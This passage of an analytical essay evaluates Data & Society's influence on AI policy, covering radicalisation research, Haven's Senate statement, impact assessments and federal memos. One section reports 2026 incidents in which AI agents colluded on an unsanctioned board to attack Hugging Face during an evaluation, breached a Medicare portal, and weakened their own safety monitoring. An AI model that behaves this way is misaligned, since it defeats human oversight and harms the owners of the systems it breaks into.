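Lewis's less noticed claim, that audiences push hosts, also has some support. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart. They then analysed the YouTube viewing of 52 who had become more willing to support illegal or violent action for a cause and 286 whose views had barely changed. Channels popular with the 52 used about 40% more angry language. What channels made mostly drove what people watched, but among the 52, anger in what they watched and anger in what channels made influenced each other. The political scientist Kevin Munger also attributes radicalisation to quick feedback between audiences and creators. But 52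 is a small sample, and the anger in what they watched fell over the year, which does not look like steady radicalisation.

Lewis was right that the algorithm was not the only route to extreme channels, and her report reached both journalists and other researchers. None of these studies measured whether guest appearances change viewers' minds. Her term spread widely, but many readers probably came away with a theory about the algorithm that she had argued against. This is a problem for the institute's strategy, because wide coverage can leave people with the wrong idea and still count as a success in its press figures.

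### Present harms and future risks

Since 2023 the institute has tried to redirect the wider debate about AI. In its report for that year, it set out to counter accounts based on hype, technosolutionism or "doomerism", its word for dwelling on catastrophe, and to draw attention to "actionable concerns over gloomy hypotheticals". Burrell, then its director of research, wrote in Poynter that ChatGPT did not mean the end for journalists.

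Haven made the fullest case on 6 December 2023, at a US Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The argument of Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already harms Americans, through biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions on benefits, abuses in policing and damage to jobs.
2. Nothing comparable supports the catastrophic scenarios. Nuclear policy rested on clear evidence of what the weapons do, whereas hypothetical AI threats are "unprovable and unfalsifiable".
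3. Laws against present harms would create the means to detect and control new ones, including compulsory testing, impact assessments, human oversight and the option not to use a system.
4. Congress should therefore begin with present harms.

She wrote that a doomsday situation was "to be sure, a risk", but objected to making it the main focus. She also argued that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, cannot settle whether those intentions are good, since a system can be perfectly aligned with a malign government.

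The first premise is well supported, but the second is overstated. People can test a prediction that AI will be able to attack computer systems. Haven relied on such tests herself when she praised researchers for checking whether generative AI could help create poisons and bioweapons. The nuclear comparison is also uncomfortable, since much of that clear evidence came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

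Researchers concerned with advanced AI can accept the first premise and much of the third and still think some risks need separate work. Haven's tools mostly start from a known system in a known use. A bias audit measures whom a hiring tool lets through, and an impact assessment covers the people a system affects. Neither shows whether an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, will behave differently when nobody seems to be checking, or how to contain it if it does. These technical questions may take years to answer. If the capability arrives before the answers, a government that waited for documented harm will have started too late, and some mistakes may be irreversible.

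The Senate AI Working Group lists "High Impact Uses of AI" and "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" as separate forums, so Haven was arguing against the way the programme divided the debate.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Haven's examples of "thought experiments" included a hyper-powerful machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information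 Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

These incidents were far from doomsday, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. But they are strong evidence against Haven's second premise, because agent attacks on other people's systems had gone from hypothetical to real in under three years. They also show a gap in her remedies. Testing is meant to be a safeguard, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Human oversight does little good if agents can interfere with the monitoring it depends on, and in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

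The third premise holds up better. Australia's long wait was a failure of reporting, and a legal duty to report could address that failure regardless of why the agent misbehaved. The public also needed an outside investigation to get an independent account of the Hugging Face attack. Rules of this kind help people worried about either sort of harm. They do not cover how engineers can keep an agent contained, and the case for separate work on that problem is now much stronger than it was when Haven spoke.

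Data & Society's latest annual report, which covers 2025 and so predates the incidents, shows no change of position. It lists the institute's priorities as democracy, workers' rights, climate and equity, none of which concerns AI systems that escape control. Yet the institute's methods would suit the subject. When an agent sets off an alarm at an AI company, somebody has to notice the alarm, decide that it matters and persuade a superior to stop the work, much as the nurses at Duke had to bring a risk score to a doctor.

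## From informing debate to engaging policymakers and building power

The last step in Data & Society's strategy depends on officials turning a new understanding of technology into new rules. In its early years the institute aimed to inform the debate and left the conclusions to others. Since 2022 it has worked more directly on the rules, first by advising the federal government and then by trying to organise people who could put pressure on governments from outside.

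### Three stages of the strategy

In her September 2022 letter *Our Critical Moment*, Haven introduced a three-year strategy for Data & Society. The institute would focus on "groups and institutions other than big tech", meaning governments, communities and social movements. She argued that society could not leave its future to whatever powerful platforms were willing to do, and called for new laws and "new centers of power". Most of her examples were still research projects, such as studies of how governments use data and how communities keep themselves safe online.

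In 2023 Data & Society put more effort into policy work aimed at particular public decisions. It says it "invested heavily" in getting its research to decision-makers "when they need it most". It sent the White House science office comments on the automated surveillance of workers and on national priorities for AI. Good timing was one of Weiss's conditions for research to affect a decision directly, and the institute was now trying to meet it.

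Data & Society's *Organizational Strategy* (2025) has four goals:

- Foundational research, which should feed into "structural fights for equity".
- Policy blueprints, which ground policy in research and help coalitions form across disciplines.
- Counternarratives to the tech industry's own accounts.
- Network power, which means bringing people together to build "collective power for tech justice".

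Through these goals, Data & Society aims to shift power from the tech industry and "tech oligarchs" to communities, movements and institutions that see ungoverned technology as a threat. It says it is neither "anti-tech nor anti-innovation".

Data & Society continued to do field research and argue against technosolutionism throughout. The biggest change was in the purpose of its network. The early institute brought people together for insight and direction, but it now wants them to act together. This was still an experiment in 2025, when the institute planned to spend one to two years on pilot projects to learn how to do it. The new strategy also gave more attention to state and local government, including what happens to a law after it passes.

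### The parts of an impact assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of how an automated system may affect people, done before or during its use, with someone accountable for acting on the result. These assessments are a good test of the strategy because the institute published a major report on them and the federal government later required its own agencies to do them.

The idea of algorithmic impact assessment came from outside the institute. A group of computer scientists proposed a "social impact statement" for algorithms in 2016. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, another research group in New York, gave public agencies a practical framework. A 2019 bill in Congress would have required large companies to assess some of their systems, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact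 Assessments*.

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and three colleagues, added a comparison with older kinds of impact assessment, including those for privacy, human rights and the environment. It identified ten parts they all share. One of its examples is Anadarko Petroleum's 2014 plan to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming.

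| Part | What it settles | The Wyoming gas wells |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Why anyone has to do it | Federal environmental law |
| Actor and forum | Who must answer, and to whom | Anadarko, to the Bureau of Land Management |
| Catalysing event | What triggers it | A plan to build on federal land |
| Time frame | When it happens | Before the bureau decided on a permit |
| Public access | Who can read it | Anyone |
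| Public consultation | Who can comment | Anyone, during a set period |
| Method | How to estimate the effects | Fieldwork, and comparison with a smaller project and with none |
| Assessors | Who does the study | Consultants whom Anadarko hired |
| Impacts | What to measure | Effects on air, water, wildlife and historic sites |
| Harms and redress | What people suffer and how they get a remedy | Steps to limit damage, and a record of what would remain |

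The actor and the forum matter most, because accountability is defined here as a relationship between them. The actor has to explain its conduct, and the forum can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A company that checks its own algorithm and publishes the results may do some good, but it isn't accountable in this sense. Neither is a company that answers to an outside forum with no power to make it change anything.

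The paper also distinguishes impacts from harms. If a hiring tool makes more errors about women than about men, the difference in error rates is an impact, which an assessor can measure. The harm is that some women unfairly lose the chance of a job. Even a careful assessor can measure the wrong thing. Facial recognition may pass every accuracy test and still discourage people from joining a protest, because it can reliably identify them.

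Moss and colleagues declined to recommend one arrangement of the ten parts because they thought affected communities should help work it out. That fits their argument but leaves officials without a procedure to adopt. The institute set up its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in 2023 to develop methods, and the lab published a toolkit in 2025.

### The White House memos

On 1 November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies run, published a draft memo on their use of AI. It issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the following March. Agencies had to assess and test any AI that significantly affected people's rights or safety, and keep monitoring it. They had to stop using any such AI that did not meet these requirements by 1 December 2024, unless they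 had a waiver or an extension.

Data & Society's annual report for 2023 says that OMB's draft "builds on our 2021 report" and on the lab's work. This is a stronger claim than Haven makes in her letter in the same report. The resemblance she pointed to is real, but it doesn't show where OMB got the idea. The lab is an especially doubtful source because it was less than a year old at the time.

The best-documented source for the 2024 memo is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office published in 2022. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) found similar definitions and some identical sentences in the two documents. President Biden's executive order had also told OMB to draw on the *Blueprint*. For the origins of impact assessments, Friedler and Selbst cite the 2016 statement, a 2017 article and the AI Now report, all of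 which came out before *Assembling Accountability*.

Sorelle Friedler helped write the 2016 statement and the *Blueprint* and contributed to the memo, while Andrew Selbst wrote the 2017 article. Friedler also appears on the institute's 2023 staff list, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who also helped write the 2016 statement, sits on its board. The institute's influence may therefore have come through people rather than through its report. An outsider can't easily tell how much the institute shaped their thinking and how much they shaped the institute's.

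Many others also tried to influence the memo. OMB received 208 submissions on the draft, including one from Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that works on technology and equity. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024) responds to the comments and describes several changes. For example, after complaints that agencies could excuse themselves too easily, OMB required them to review each waiver every year and publish a summary of the reasons.

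The result was still weak by the standard of *Assembling Accountability*. An agency's own chief AI officer oversees its compliance and can grant the waivers, so the actor and the forum are largely the same. Some commenters wanted OMB to make budgets depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that penalty. Agencies had to seek public feedback only "where appropriate".

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and on 3 April OMB replaced the memo. Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much survived. The new memo kept impact assessments, monitoring, appeals and the duty to stop using AI that doesn't comply. OMB cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700, merged the two categories of risky AI into one, "high-impact" AI, and removed the explicit discussion of equity. Agencies no longer had to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or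 offer them a way to opt out.

The assessments still cover "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties", according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025). The law firm Wiley explained in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* that agencies had 365 days to document that they were following the rules. The 2025 memo remains the basis for federal reporting. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually.

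Impact assessments probably survived more because of law than persuasion. Congress had ordered OMB to issue guidance of this kind in 2020 and again in 2022, and Trump had signed an order on federal AI principles in his first term. His second administration disliked Biden's guidance but still had to write its own.

### The labour board memo

Haven told ACM that the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal law on union organising, had cited the institute's work on algorithmic management "as foundational" in a November 2022 memo. The memo, *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022), is dated 31 October. In it, Abruzzo told regional staff that she would urge the board to protect workers from intrusive monitoring that interferes with their right to organise.

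Abruzzo took her definition of algorithmic management from a 2019 explainer by the institute's researchers Alexandra Mateescu and Aiha Nguyen, which she cited in her first footnote. But for evidence of what employers do, she cited newspapers, law articles and other research groups, and she based her legal argument on the board's past decisions and court rulings. "Foundational" therefore overstates the institute's role. It supplied a name and a description for the problem, which is a conceptual use of research that is unusually easy to trace.

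The memo had little time to change anything. Abruzzo could argue for a new legal framework, but only the board could adopt it. In February 2025 her successor, acting general counsel William Cowen, rescinded the memo in memorandum GC 25-05. Her policy depended on who held her office, whereas OMB's guidance was based on statutes.

### Committees, states and cities

Haven also served on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, from 2022 to 2025 and chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety, according to Data & Society's *Janet Haven*. In the committee's first-year report, she led a dissent by several members who wanted the recommendations to focus on a national strategy that put civil and human rights, including workers' rights, first. The dissent suggests that she had not persuaded the majority, though she told ACM that the same report included an extensive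 recommendation on sociotechnical research. The institute says the dissent helped get her invited to the Senate forum.

The Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, an institute programme that connects researchers with people in government, organised the 2023 meeting on Biden's executive order. Such access depends on officials wanting advice. By June 2025 the institute was addressing the federal government mainly as a critic. In a statement to the House Oversight Committee, Alice Marwick, Brian Chen and three colleagues warned that the government's adoption of AI threatened the rule of law and could harm millions of Americans. Haven's letter in the 2025 annual report refers to "congressional testimony", but this was a written statement for the record.

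Her letter also says the institute worked with "state leaders in Colorado and California" to assess where AI helps communities and where it harms them. The evidence it links to is modest. The Colorado link leads to an article about the state delaying its AI law, which the headline treats as a sign of the tech lobby's power, and the California link leads to a pilot with the city of San José. The institute has since taken its chatbot research to the states too, in a March 2026 policy brief that recommended limits on how companies design chatbots for mental health support.

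San José was the lab's first pilot. Through the city and the GovAI Coalition, a network of public servants, the institute gave city IT departments ready-made materials for evaluating AI and consulting residents. Data & Society's *Our Impact* says the partnership helped bring such materials to more than 900 governments and agencies. It is unknown how many of them carried out an assessment or changed a purchase because of one.

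The institute's main lesson from the lab is about timing. Meg Young, who led the project, says people feel "forced into a reactive position" because schools and workplaces adopt AI without consulting them. Moss and colleagues had warned that an assessment achieves little if it comes too late to alter the system. *Gear Shift* (2025), by Young and three co-authors, therefore takes up a promising subject, how residents can influence what a public agency buys.

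Young now directs AI Civics, which began in 2026 with the Digital Public Library of America as its first partner. The programme aims to build a national coalition that teaches people how to influence local decisions about AI. It is too new to have shown results, but it is the clearest attempt so far to carry out the 2025 strategy, because it tries to give residents their own influence instead of speaking to officials for them.

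### Do officials act on research?

The best experimental evidence comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments run with a national association of municipalities in Brazil. In one, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. The researchers then offered them the results of a real trial. On average, officials would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results, and they moved their estimates towards the findings, though about a quarter did not change their minds.

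The other experiment tested whether officials act on research. From 1,818 mayors at a convention in 2016, the researchers chose 881 at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials showing that such letters work. About 38% of the invited mayors came. In a survey of local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group used the letters. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation itself raised it by only about 4 points (0.38 × 10).

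This is good evidence that showing research to officials can change policy, but the conditions were favourable. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without much help. The researchers acknowledge that the session may have worked by drawing attention to unpaid taxes, or that a plain recommendation might have done as well. Data & Society usually asks more of officials. An impact assessment, for example, takes staff time and may stop a project that a department wants. The officials in Brazil also valued large studies more than small ones, which is a disadvantage for an institute that relies on interviews and observation.

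The institute's closest equivalent to the reminder letter is its package for city IT departments, which is specific and fairly easy to adopt. The institute could test the package in much the same way. If the GovAI Coalition offered training first to a random half of the interested cities, the institute could check a year later whether they had completed more assessments than the rest.

### Credit, reversals and credibility

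No such experiment is possible for a single federal memo, so the institute's share of the credit will remain uncertain. Its defenders can fairly reply that most policies have many contributors and that an organisation can help without being decisive. But the institute could still offer better evidence than a resemblance. Its researchers are good at interviewing people about their work, so they could ask the officials who drafted the memo what they had read and whom they had consulted. The institute could then publish the answers, even if few of the officials mentioned its report.

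Working with states and cities offers some protection against a change of president, but political obstacles remain, as the delay in Colorado suggests, and Congress could override state laws. In 2025, Chen and Serena Oduro wrote a brief against proposals to ban state regulation of AI. Legislation takes longer to win than a favorable memo, but what happened to the two federal memos suggests that it is worth the wait.

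The declared aim of shifting power creates a different problem. The institute's fieldwork depends on access, and a company or hospital may hesitate to admit researchers whose employer wants to weaken the tech industry. Officials who disagree with its politics also have an easy reason to ignore its findings. The institute can reply that research always serves somebody's purposes and that it is more honest to state them. The Brazilian experiment can't settle this, because the evidence came through a nonpartisan association and well-known universities, and Hjort and colleagues left open how officials would respond to other sources. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a commentary on the study, warns that many "motivated actors" may offer local officials selective evidence. That description fits technology companies and could also fit an institute with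 a cause.

The cause has already affected how the institute describes its own research in one case. In its account of its impact, Data & Society includes Sepsis Watch among the systems that were "eroding the professional norms that make good care possible", although Elish and Watkins had credited Duke's nurses with repairing the disruption the tool caused. A hospital manager who read only the institute's summary might decide against buying such a tool, when the study might have persuaded them to buy it and give the nurses more time and training.
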